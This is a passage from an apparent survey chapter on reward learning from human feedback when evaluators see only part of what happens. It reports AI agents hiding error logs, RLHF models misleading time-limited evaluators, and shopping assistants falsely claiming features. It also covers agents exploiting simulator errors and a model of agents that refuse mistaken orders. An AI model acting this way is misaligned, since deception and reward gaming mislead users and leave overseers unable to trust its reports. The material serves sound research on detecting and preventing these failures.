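To describe such failures in general, Lang and colleagues measure how far the person's estimate is off in each direction:

$$E^+(\vec s)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)-G(\vec s)\big) \qquad E^-(\vec s)=\max\big(0,\;G(\vec s)-G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)\big)$$

$E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ is the underestimation error. A bar over either one means its average under a policy. The comparison is between a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one that is truly best.

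A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes people overestimate more than the reference does and also looks better to them:

$$\bar E^+(\pi)>\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The agent that hides errors meets both conditions. Its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with 0 for the agent that logs errors. The definition doesn't refer to intentions, so an agent can meet it without planning to deceive anyone if its training favours behaviour that people overrate.

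A policy shows *overjustification* if it makes people underestimate less than the reference does, at the expense of true return:

$$\bar E^-(\pi)<\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the other 45 to discuss what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would give the advisor a fuller picture of it but would be a poor use of the meeting.

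The CUDA example produces overjustification when the installation is unlikely to work. Suppose it succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True expected return | Believed, at 50% suspicion | Believed, at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

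At 90% suspicion, training selects an agent that attempts an installation it will probably fail at, because stopping would look like hiding a failure. At 50% suspicion, it selects the agent that hides errors, the worst of the three. No level of suspicion leads to the right policy. An agent that hides errors leaves a log that either matches that of an agent that stopped or shows a success, so it always looks better on average than stopping. Lang and colleagues show that this happens whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three.

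Trust can do as much damage as suspicion. In the paper's other main example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a numerical package. By default, the NumPy installer logs only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. Success is worth 5 and failure is worth -1. A long log that proves success annoys the person, which reduces its value to 4. With an even chance of success, installing quietly is worth 2 on average, installing with the long log is worth 1.5 and skipping NumPy is worth 0. If the person is 90% sure that silence means success, skipping appears to be worth 4.5, and training selects an agent that skips NumPy. If they are only 10% sure, training selects an agent that installs it with the long log.

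Strictly by the definitions, the agent that skips NumPy shows both failures. It inflates its apparent performance, and it also removes the small underestimation that a quiet success would have caused. The second effect counts as overjustification even though the agent justifies nothing in the ordinary sense, so the name is slightly misleading.

### When one of the two must occur

Lang and colleagues consider the case where each state always produces the same observation. They prove that if $\pi^*$ is truly best but does not look best, and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks best but is not truly best, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

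The reason fits in a few lines. For any policy, the believed return differs from the true one by the overestimation minus the underestimation:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, so the left side is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. The right side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Deceptive inflation is a rise in overestimation together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, and overjustification is a fall in underestimation together with the lower $J$.

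The theorem applies only when the policy that looks best is not the best policy, and it does not guarantee any minimum amount of damage. A person who overrates every log by the same amount does no harm, because the error does not change which policy ranks highest.

If the person knew the agent's exact policy and the true dynamics, and updated their beliefs perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$, because their mistakes about individual logs would average out. Someone who knew that the agent always hides CUDA errors would treat every silent log as a failure. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, since training keeps changing the policy and therefore what a silent log means. Continuing to collect feedback, which helped in the Atari games, may help less here. People watching those games could see that the agent had stopped making progress, but people reading a log with the error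 messages removed can't see that anything went wrong.

Two simplifications probably make the model optimistic. It assumes that people weigh expected returns sensibly, apart from some random variation. It also assumes that observations depend only on the state of the world, so it doesn't cover an agent that writes its own report of what it did. Such an agent could make itself look good in the report without having to hide an error message.

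### When knowing the person's beliefs is enough

A learner that knew how the person interprets each log could credit their judgment to what they believed had happened. Lang and colleagues ask how much of the true return function this would recover. Their answer is that another return function $\tilde G$ predicts exactly the same choices if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\,G'(\vec s)=0 \;\text{ for every } \vec o$$

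where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is itself a sum of rewards for individual states. In words, a change to the returns is invisible if it averages out to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever they see. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the ambiguity. No amount of data of the same kind reduces it.

The CUDA example remains ambiguous even if the learner has the person's beliefs exactly right. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the person considers both equally likely, the learner can infer only the average of the two rewards from their choices, which is 10. Rewards of 30 for success with errors switched off and −10 for ordinary success have the same average, so they fit the choices just as well as the true rewards. An agent trained on them would hide its errors.

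In the NumPy example the ambiguity disappears, although the person still cannot tell a quiet success from a skipped installation. Three other logs each have only one explanation: the agent did nothing, it failed at NumPy without installing Python, or it failed at NumPy after installing Python. Skipping NumPy passes through states that also occur in those sequences, so its return equals the return of failing after installing Python, plus the return of doing nothing, minus the return of failing without Python. The learner can then work out the return of a quiet success from the average of the two returns that the person cannot tell apart.

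Lang and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner in four versions of these examples. The standard learner never found the best policy, while the learner that knew the person's beliefs found it in three. It failed in the fourth, a CUDA case, because of the ambiguity. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also construct a case in which some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the problem would.

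The learner doesn't need a perfect account of the person's beliefs. When there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportionally small error in the inferred returns. But the constant of proportionality can be large if the beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity, so the guarantee is weaker for a person who can barely tell two important outcomes apart.

### Modelling beliefs as features

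The harder problem is getting hold of $B$ at all. Beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of states in a computer. Lang and Forré suggest that people think in terms of a modest number of features, such as whether code is valid or has a security hole. Let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $\omega$ is really present in a trajectory $\xi$, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ how strongly the person believes it to be present after seeing $o$. If $R_\omega$ is how much the person likes each feature, then

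$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega \qquad\qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o)=\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

The true return and the person's feedback use the same $R$, but the return depends on the real features and the feedback depends on the believed ones. For simplicity, the main theory assumes that people report $G_{\mathcal O}$ as a number instead of making comparisons.

A few ratings can then be enough to infer a person's preferences. In one example, a child rates stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. A story with rule-breaking and a moral gets −3, a non-linear one with a moral gets 1, and a scary one with a moral gets 0. A story with three units of non-linearity and two of moral lessons gets 4. The only weights that fit all four ratings are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linearity, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral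 lessons. Given a way to measure these features, a developer could predict the child's rating of any other story.

In another example, a programmer reviews code and misses a security hole. If they notice no holes in any of the code they review, their ratings don't show how much they mind holes, and a reward function that favours holes fits the feedback as well as the true one. Adding one piece of code with a hole they notice solves the problem. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the programmer gives 2 to the code whose hole they missed and −3 to similar code whose hole they found. A learner that knows which hole they missed treats the 2 as a rating of code without a hole and concludes that a hole lowers the reward by 5, without the programmer having to correct the mistaken rating.

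Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ambiguity disappears. This happens if the real features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of feature combinations the person has believed they saw. This suggests collecting feedback on a set of examples in which each important feature is obvious at least once.

This still assumes that the builder knows the person's features and how the person perceives them. To weaken this assumption, Lang and Forré propose using a stand-in model that *covers* the true one, meaning that whatever the person's weights are, some weights in the stand-in reproduce both the true returns and the person's feedback. If the stand-in is also complete, any weights in it that fit the feedback give the correct return for every trajectory, so the builder doesn't need to identify the person's actual features.

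A stand-in is sure to cover the true model if each of the person's features is a fixed weighted sum of the stand-in's features, with the same weights for what really happened and for what the person believes happened. A long list of detailed features makes this more likely. But a covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the true one, so more features call for more varied examples or further assumptions about the person.

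Lang and Forré illustrate such assumptions with a hand and a button on a 2-by-2 grid. The person looks from below and cannot tell the upper row from the lower. The stand-in treats each arrangement of hand and button as separate, and only pressing the button can earn a reward. If the rewards are otherwise unrestricted, a bonus for pressing in one arrangement and an equal penalty for pressing in its mirror image cancel out in everything the person sees. This ambiguity disappears if the builder assumes that the person does not care whether the scene is mirrored.

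For realistic tasks, they propose building the stand-in from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Research on sparse autoencoders offers one reason for hope, because these translate a language model's internal representations into features that people can interpret, using a linear map of the kind the theory needs. The proposal is preliminary and includes no experiments. It is also demanding, because the stand-in has to reproduce the person's mistakes. For example, a model that spots a security hole the reviewer missed has the right $\lambda$ for that code but the wrong $\epsilon$.

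### Evaluators working against the clock

An evaluator with access to everything the agent did can still lack the time to check all of it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to such people. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, small even at the time, and had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF.

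In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

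For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with two reward models. One was fitted to careful judgments of similar arguments, and the other to general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, they had too few human judgments, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

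| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. This pattern is what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, with the untrained model as the baseline.

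Carelessness does not seem to be the reason. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, although the result for the ten programmers was barely significant (p = 0.049).

The trained and untrained reading models both made up evidence, but the trained model's fabrications were more persuasive and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complex structure, which made evaluators more likely to run tests instead of reading the code. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's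 first test. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at finding flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on their model.

Later work casts doubt on the cause of these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

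A reader commenting on a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describes asking Claude Fable 5 to check the original code. Claude found truncated inputs, along with a few possible bugs in the training algorithm that the reader had not verified. Truncation could matter a great deal, because a model that never receives the relevant part of a passage has little chance of finding the right answer. Training would then mainly improve its arguments. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness as a check, the model was correct more often and its mistakes misled people far less often. This does not rule out truncation as an explanation, because a model can learn to guess better from half a passage.

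The bugs affect the training, not the evaluators' judgments, so it is still true that people given three or ten minutes approved most of the trained reading model's wrong answers and nearly half of the trained programming model's wrong programs. It is now uncertain whether ordinary RLHF, with complete inputs, pushes a model toward outputs like these. A developer can check this on their own model by having evaluators judge outputs from before and after training under normal working conditions, then comparing their approval with answers established without a time limit. If approval rises but correctness does not, training has only made the outputs more convincing.

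## Collecting better-informed judgments

The methods so far are meant to interpret people's existing judgments correctly. A developer can also collect better-informed judgments by telling people relevant facts beforehand or waiting until they have seen the consequences. This matters most where a better formula for interpreting judgments can't help, such as when each judgment covers a single answer from a language model.

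### Beliefs about the agent's skill

People can be wrong about how capable the agent is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. Someone who watches a clip of each and assumes the car will always drive that well prefers the cliff road. If the trained car steers slightly less precisely than the one in the clip, it may go over the edge. Someone who underestimates the car teaches it to take the long road even when it could drive the short one safely.

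Suppose that arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the long road is worth 6 and going over the cliff is worth −100. If the car falls with probability $p$, the cliff road is worth $10(1-p)-100p$, so it is the better choice only if $p$ is below about 3.6%. A person who puts the risk at 1% values the cliff road at 8.9 and prefers it. If the real risk after training is 10%, the cliff road is worth −1, which is 7 less than the long road.

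Dandekar and colleagues propose a belief-based preference model, in which a clip's score depends on the policy $\pi_b$ that the person imagines the agent will follow after training:

$$\text{score}(h)=\sum_t \gamma^t\big(Q_{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)-V_{\pi_b}(s_t)\big)$$

Here $Q_{\pi_b}$ is the total reward the person expects if the agent takes the action shown and then follows $\pi_b$, and $V_{\pi_b}$ is what they expect if it follows $\pi_b$ from the start. The person compares each action with what the imagined agent would normally do. If they imagine a perfect agent, this becomes the cumulative advantage model.

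The ideal belief, in this theory, is one that leads to the best possible agent after training on the available comparisons. With unlimited error-free comparisons and an agent that can carry out any policy, people should assume a perfect agent. Otherwise they should have in mind the best agent that training can actually produce. If a person's estimate of $Q$ differs from the ideal by $\delta$ for one action in one state, the expected return $J$ of the trained agent satisfies

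$$J(\pi_\delta)\;\ge\; J(\pi_{\text{ideal}})-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound holds because an error of $\delta$ in a state can make an action look best only if that action is at most $\delta$ worse than the best one. The agent then loses at most $\delta$ on each visit to that state, and discounting limits the total weight of all visits to $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the car example, the belief is off by 9.9 and the loss is only 7, because the car meets the fork once. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound would allow a loss of 990, which could happen only if the car met the same fork at every step.

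The proof assumes single-step clips, choices with no randomness, and an agent that stores a separate action for each state and respects every recorded preference. If there are several errors, the largest replaces $\delta$. A tighter version of the bound weights each error by the share of discounted time the trained agent spends in that state, so errors about states it rarely visits add little to the bound. Another version allows for noisy choices. The bound does not cover neural networks, where an error about one state can change behaviour in others.

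### Accurate beliefs on a grid

Dandekar and colleagues then trained agents on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth -200. They limited the agents' skill by making them act at random part of the time, and varied how much randomness the simulated labellers assumed. The table gives the average return after training.

| Randomness the labeller assumes | Agent with 0% | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
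|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result for three of the four agents. The exception was the agent with 10% randomness, which scored 3.11 with labels that assumed a perfect agent and 1.47 with accurate ones, a difference far larger than the margins of error. Labels that assumed 10% randomness also gave the worst results for the two clumsiest agents, so those labels may have suited the training method badly regardless of the agent.

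For the perfect agent, labels based on any assumed randomness led to a loss of at least 4.4. For the agents with 30% and 50% randomness, labels based on assumed perfection led to losses of only 0.4 and 1.1. Underrating a good agent therefore did more harm here than overrating a poor one, although the cliff road example might suggest the opposite.

### Briefing people before they judge

The same researchers tested whether a briefing changes real people's judgments by asking 259 people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in every clip, but in one clip of each pair it drove faster and left less room for error, for example by overtaking a slow car instead of staying behind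 it.

After removing people who failed attention checks and evening out the groups, the researchers analysed 46 people in each, using only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you draw one person from each group at random, the one who saw the crashes will be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious.

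Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crashes and 0.847 for the safe drive). Two opposite briefings can thus lead people to different judgments, but a developer usually has to choose between one briefing and none, and the study found no clear difference between those options. A crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general. The researchers asked participants what skills the car still needed, and GPT-4 rated the answers of those who had seen the crashes as less favourable about its safety. This suggests that beliefs about the car changed, although people who have just watched a crash would probably mention safety anyway.

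Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about known limits, such as a vehicle's restricted turning radius, or alternating labelling with training and showing labellers the latest version each time. An early version will usually drive worse than the finished one, so labellers also need some idea of how much it will improve. Otherwise they may underrate the finished version, which was the worse mistake on the grid.

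A developer could use the same clips to manipulate people. One who wants a fast car could show only clean drives, which would make labellers more likely to approve of overtaking. Dandekar and colleagues consider a briefing manipulative if its clips are selected to push the labels in a preferred direction. For a truthful briefing, they recommend showing a representative sample of the current agent's runs, including failures. This rule is harder to apply to a written briefing, because its author has to decide which facts to include.

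People can also follow a briefing well and still provide worse training data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to compare clips by partial return. A learner that assumed this formula then recovered worse rewards from them than from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to partial return itself, which can leave the reward underdetermined. Developers should therefore judge a briefing by the resulting agent as well as by whether people understood it.

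### Asking after the consequences

A briefing can include only what someone already knows. For anything else, the rating has to wait for the outcome.

Waiting matters especially when the agent talks to the person who rates it, as the analysis in *RLHS* explains. Let $b$ be what the person believes about the state of the world after the conversation, $P$ the best available estimate of the true state, and $U(s)$ how well things will turn out for the person if the state is $s$. Then

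$$\text{rating before the outcome} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad \text{rating after the outcome} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

An agent can raise the first rating by giving better advice or by making $b$ more optimistic. The second is often easier. In one example, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The assistant had information that televisions for $1,438 and $1,860 had 8K, but none about the resolution of a third, for $1,010. When trained on immediate ratings, the assistant recommended the $1,010 television, claiming it had 8K, and the customer bought it. Until the television arrived, this would have seemed to the customer like the best possible answer.

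*RLHS* collects ratings after the outcome of a choice is known. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and then buys one of three products or nothing. A language model serving as a world model predicts the consequences, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K. An evaluator then compares the service with that of another shop, and the assistant trains on these comparisons. Simulation avoids the delay of real purchases and the ethical problem of giving real people bad advice.

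In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B served as both the world model and the simulated person. In a separate check, its preferences agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. The score for real usefulness was 1 for the cheapest suitable product, less for a more expensive suitable one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings with a standard reinforcement learning method, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but usefulness fell to −0.71, worse than if customers had bought nothing. Training with simulated outcomes instead gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a usefulness of 0.18.

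The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the assistant, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
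| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who asked only for the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants. The study compared finished assistants, so it doesn't show how well real people would label training data after seeing simulated outcomes. The researchers also assigned the features that participants shopped for.

A later paper by the same group, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined how training on immediate satisfaction affects an assistant's statements. It counted how often Llama-3-8B told customers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted. When the model had no information about the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Separate multiple-choice questions suggested that the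 model still had much the same information as before but no longer based its answers on it. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, describes a similar pressure in emotional conversations, where single-session ratings favour validation even when it leads to worse longer-term outcomes.

How much of the future an evaluator needs to see depends on how long the consequences last. If they see $N$ steps, their estimate of the difference between two agents can still be off by

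$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes about 460 steps to bring this below the range of a single step's reward. One step may be enough for a television, but career advice would need far more.

An accurate outcome can still leave out something important. One assistant trained with simulated outcomes told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, because the simulation showed only the features of the chosen product. Training with full information about all the products would show that the claim was false, but real customers rarely get that much information.

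### When the simulator is wrong

The case for simulated outcomes in *RLHS* holds even if the simulator is imperfect. The world model doesn't see the conversation, so the assistant can't change the simulated outcome by convincing a customer that a television has 8K resolution. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the assistant's own much smaller model, usefulness fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But this was a fairly easy test, because the simulator mainly had to report the features of listed products.

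An agent can also exploit an error it did not cause. If the simulator wrongly lists one brand as 8K, simulated customers who buy that brand will be pleased, and training will favour recommending it. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how such errors grow. In WebShop, a test environment that imitates an online shop, an agent had to buy products that met every requirement. It trained inside a language model that predicted the shop's pages and whether each purchase succeeded, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the actual WebShop.

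After 30 training updates, the simulator counted 37 failures as successes out of 1,024 attempts. After 75 updates, it counted 131, while the number of successes it counted as failures stayed between 8 and 12. We would not expect random errors to increase in only one direction, so the agent was probably learning to do what the simulator overrated.

Training at least partly in the real environment, WebShop, helped. After 150 updates, an agent trained only in the simulator succeeded on 56.5% of test tasks, and one trained only in WebShop succeeded on 63.5%. Agents that spent the first 30 updates in WebShop and then trained on a mixture of the two succeeded on 64.5% to 68.5%. With 200 test tasks, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

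It also mattered which results were checked. The training method compared eight attempts at the same task, so if the simulator wrongly passed all eight, correcting all of them changed nothing. Mao and colleagues therefore checked the groups of attempts where they expected a correction to change the training signal most. When they started with an agent that had already had 75 updates in the simulator and checked a quarter of the groups, this method led to 61.0% success, compared with 53.5% when the checks were random. But they first needed 13,248 checked results to estimate where errors were likely.

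A developer may not need a simulator when real outcomes are already on record. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training models to predict events whose results are already known, with all later information removed from the input. A shop could use past sales and returns similarly, although its records would not show how much customers would have liked the products they didn't buy.

### Delayed ratings from real users

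A developer can also ask real users to rate a conversation again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation and prompts them again when they open an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks. They rated 71 of the 182 recorded conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

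Participants changed 40 trust ratings, lowering 32 of them (p = 0.045). One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, and then learned that the policy had been repealed. The statistical evidence is weak, because trust was the only one of five qualities that changed significantly. Even if nothing had really changed, five independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time. The second prompt also asked whether people would now rate the conversation differently, which may have encouraged them to revise their ratings. The researchers did not measure objective outcomes, so they can't separate better judgment from hindsight bias. They also note that linking ratings to later events requires sensitive data about people's online activity.

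### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a designer has $1,000 to find out which of two answers a shopping assistant should give. In the honest answer, the assistant recommends a product that certainly has the required feature. In the hopeful answer, it recommends a cheaper one that may not. In this invented example, a rating costs $1 if given immediately, $2 after a briefing and $10 after the purchase, when the rater knows the outcome. Raters choose the honest answer 40% of the time immediately, 55% after a briefing and 70% after the purchase.

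| How the designer spends $1,000 | Ratings | Share choosing the honest answer | Margin of error | Chance that the majority chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 1,000 | 40% | ±3 points | almost 0 |
| Ratings after a briefing | 500 | 55% | ±4 points | 99% |
| Delayed ratings | 100 | 70% | ±9 points | over 99.9% |

Buying more immediate ratings would only make the designer more confident in the wrong answer. But if all three groups chose the honest answer 55% of the time, most of 1,000 immediate ratings would favor it 99.9% of the time, compared with only about 84% for 100 delayed ratings. So the designer needs to know whether the groups differ before spending most of the money. A pilot with 50 ratings of each kind costs $650 and is usually enough to distinguish 40% from 70%, though not 55% from 70%. That cost is too high for one pair of answers but reasonable for a project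 that will collect thousands of ratings.

If the groups agree, the designer should buy more immediate ratings. This was the wrong choice if the reward model keeps getting better at predicting ratings but returns and complaints do not fall. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, but not after clarifying questions. Models trained to predict these ratings scored wordy answers higher than questions, and the team decided not to train the chatbot directly on them.

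Briefing is the better choice when people lack a fact that the designer can truthfully tell them in advance, such as that the assistant sometimes guesses at features. If briefed ratings differ from immediate ones but are no closer to delayed ones, the briefing has changed people's answers without making them better informed. Tired or confused raters are also a warning sign, especially if the briefing asks them to calculate something.

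Delayed ratings are worth collecting when the consequences arrive soon, the person can see them, and they depend mostly on the agent's advice. They are the wrong choice when luck, such as whether the courier dropped the television, strongly affects the ratings and the budget is too small to collect enough of them to average this out. A low response rate is also a problem, because people with a complaint may be more likely to reply. If the designer simulates outcomes to save money, they should still collect ratings from some real purchases as a check. If simulated satisfaction rises while real satisfaction does not, the agent is learning the simulator's mistakes.

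## Deciding whether to follow a mistaken order

An agent can know a person's goals well and still receive an order that works against those goals. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model of what the person gains or loses if the agent may refuse. At each step the person gives an order, and the agent is then free to take any action. The person knows their reward function, but the agent has to learn it from the orders.

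The reward for an action is a weighted sum of the action's features. A cup of coffee might have a strength, a temperature and an amount of sugar, and the person's weights $\theta$ are how much they care about each. Most of the results concern steps that don't affect each other, so today's coffee has no influence on tomorrow's options.

Obedience is the probability that the agent's action $a_n$ at step $n$ is the one the person ordered, $o_n$. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward the person can expect compared with having an agent that always obeys:

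$$\mathcal O_n=P(a_n=o_n) \qquad\qquad \Delta_n=\mathbb E\big[r(s_n,a_n)-r(s_n,o_n)\big]$$

The autonomy advantage compares the reward for the agent's action with the reward for the action it was ordered to take, whereas the advantage of an action compares that action with the best one available. When the agent obeys, the difference is zero, so the autonomy advantage can be positive only if the agent sometimes disobeys.

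### What a person gains from an agent that can refuse

The people in this model make mistakes at random. They choose an order with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$, where $Q$ is how good the action really is. A larger $\beta$ here means a less reliable person, the opposite of what it means in the Boltzmann rule as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write it.

Suppose a person chooses between two drinks, and the better one is worth 1 more to them. With $\beta = 1$, they order the better drink 73% of the time. An agent that has learned their tastes always serves the better drink, so it follows 73% of the orders and earns 0.27 more per round than an obedient agent. With $\beta = 2$, only 62% of the orders are right, and this autonomy advantage rises to 0.38.

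Milli and colleagues prove that any agent whose estimate of the weights converges on the truth eventually follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one. Less reliable people have more to gain from such an agent in the long run, but their orders carry less information, so the agent takes longer to learn from them.

The best possible agent can act before it knows the weights for certain. It picks the action with the highest average reward across all the weights that might explain the orders so far, giving more probable weights more influence. Obeying is always one of its options, so its expected reward is never lower than an obedient agent's.

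This agent obeys every order if and only if the person is rational, meaning in this model that they always order the best action. If the agent knows the person is rational, it can rule out any weights under which any order so far, including the current one, was not the best. The current order is then best under all the remaining weights, so the agent follows it. If the person sometimes orders an action that isn't the best, the agent will eventually know their weights well enough to recognise a bad order.

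Here, "rational" means choosing what is actually best. Fred draws a sensible conclusion from what he believes about the boxes, but he is not rational in this sense because box A is not the best choice.

### Errors that do not average out

In this model, the agent and the person see the same features of the options, and the agent does better only because it can average over the person's random errors. With two options, the Boltzmann rule always makes the person more likely to order the better one, however unreliable they are, so given enough orders, the correct ones will outnumber the mistaken ones.

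That is not true of Fred. Suppose he orders box A ten times, each time with the same false belief, and the agent treats any mistakes as random. The agent considers only the chance of getting a diamond, which it puts at 5% for box A and 95% for box B. Because Fred keeps ordering the box with the lower chance, the agent concludes that he dislikes diamonds, and it obeys all ten orders. Then Fred asks for a diamond in plain view in an open box, next to an empty box. The agent gives him the empty box. It would need ten correct orders of this kind to revise its conclusion about diamonds.

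Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people are not "truly noisily rational", and cite work by Evans and colleagues that allows for false beliefs. The guarantee for the best possible agent does not require errors to be random. It also covers an agent that correctly models how Fred's beliefs lead to his orders, and such an agent could help him from the first order. But the guarantee does not hold if the agent mistakes a persistent false belief for noise.

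### When the agent's own model is wrong

An agent can also be mistaken about the person. Milli and colleagues studied agents that use maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the orders so far most probable, with no prior assumptions about what people want. After one order, such an agent chooses weights that make the ordered action the best one, if any exist, and so it obeys. An agent with strong prior assumptions might refuse the first order.

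The maximum-likelihood agent also acts the same way whatever level of random error it assumes. If it assumes twice the true $\beta$, its estimated weights double, but the ranking of the actions stays the same. The theoretically best agent's actions can depend on the $\beta$ it assumes, because that value determines how far the orders can shift its prior. Milli and colleagues take this difference as a reason to prefer the simpler maximum-likelihood method. That method's insensitivity to $\beta$ doesn't help with Fred, since no value of $\beta$ describes someone who reliably picks the worse box.

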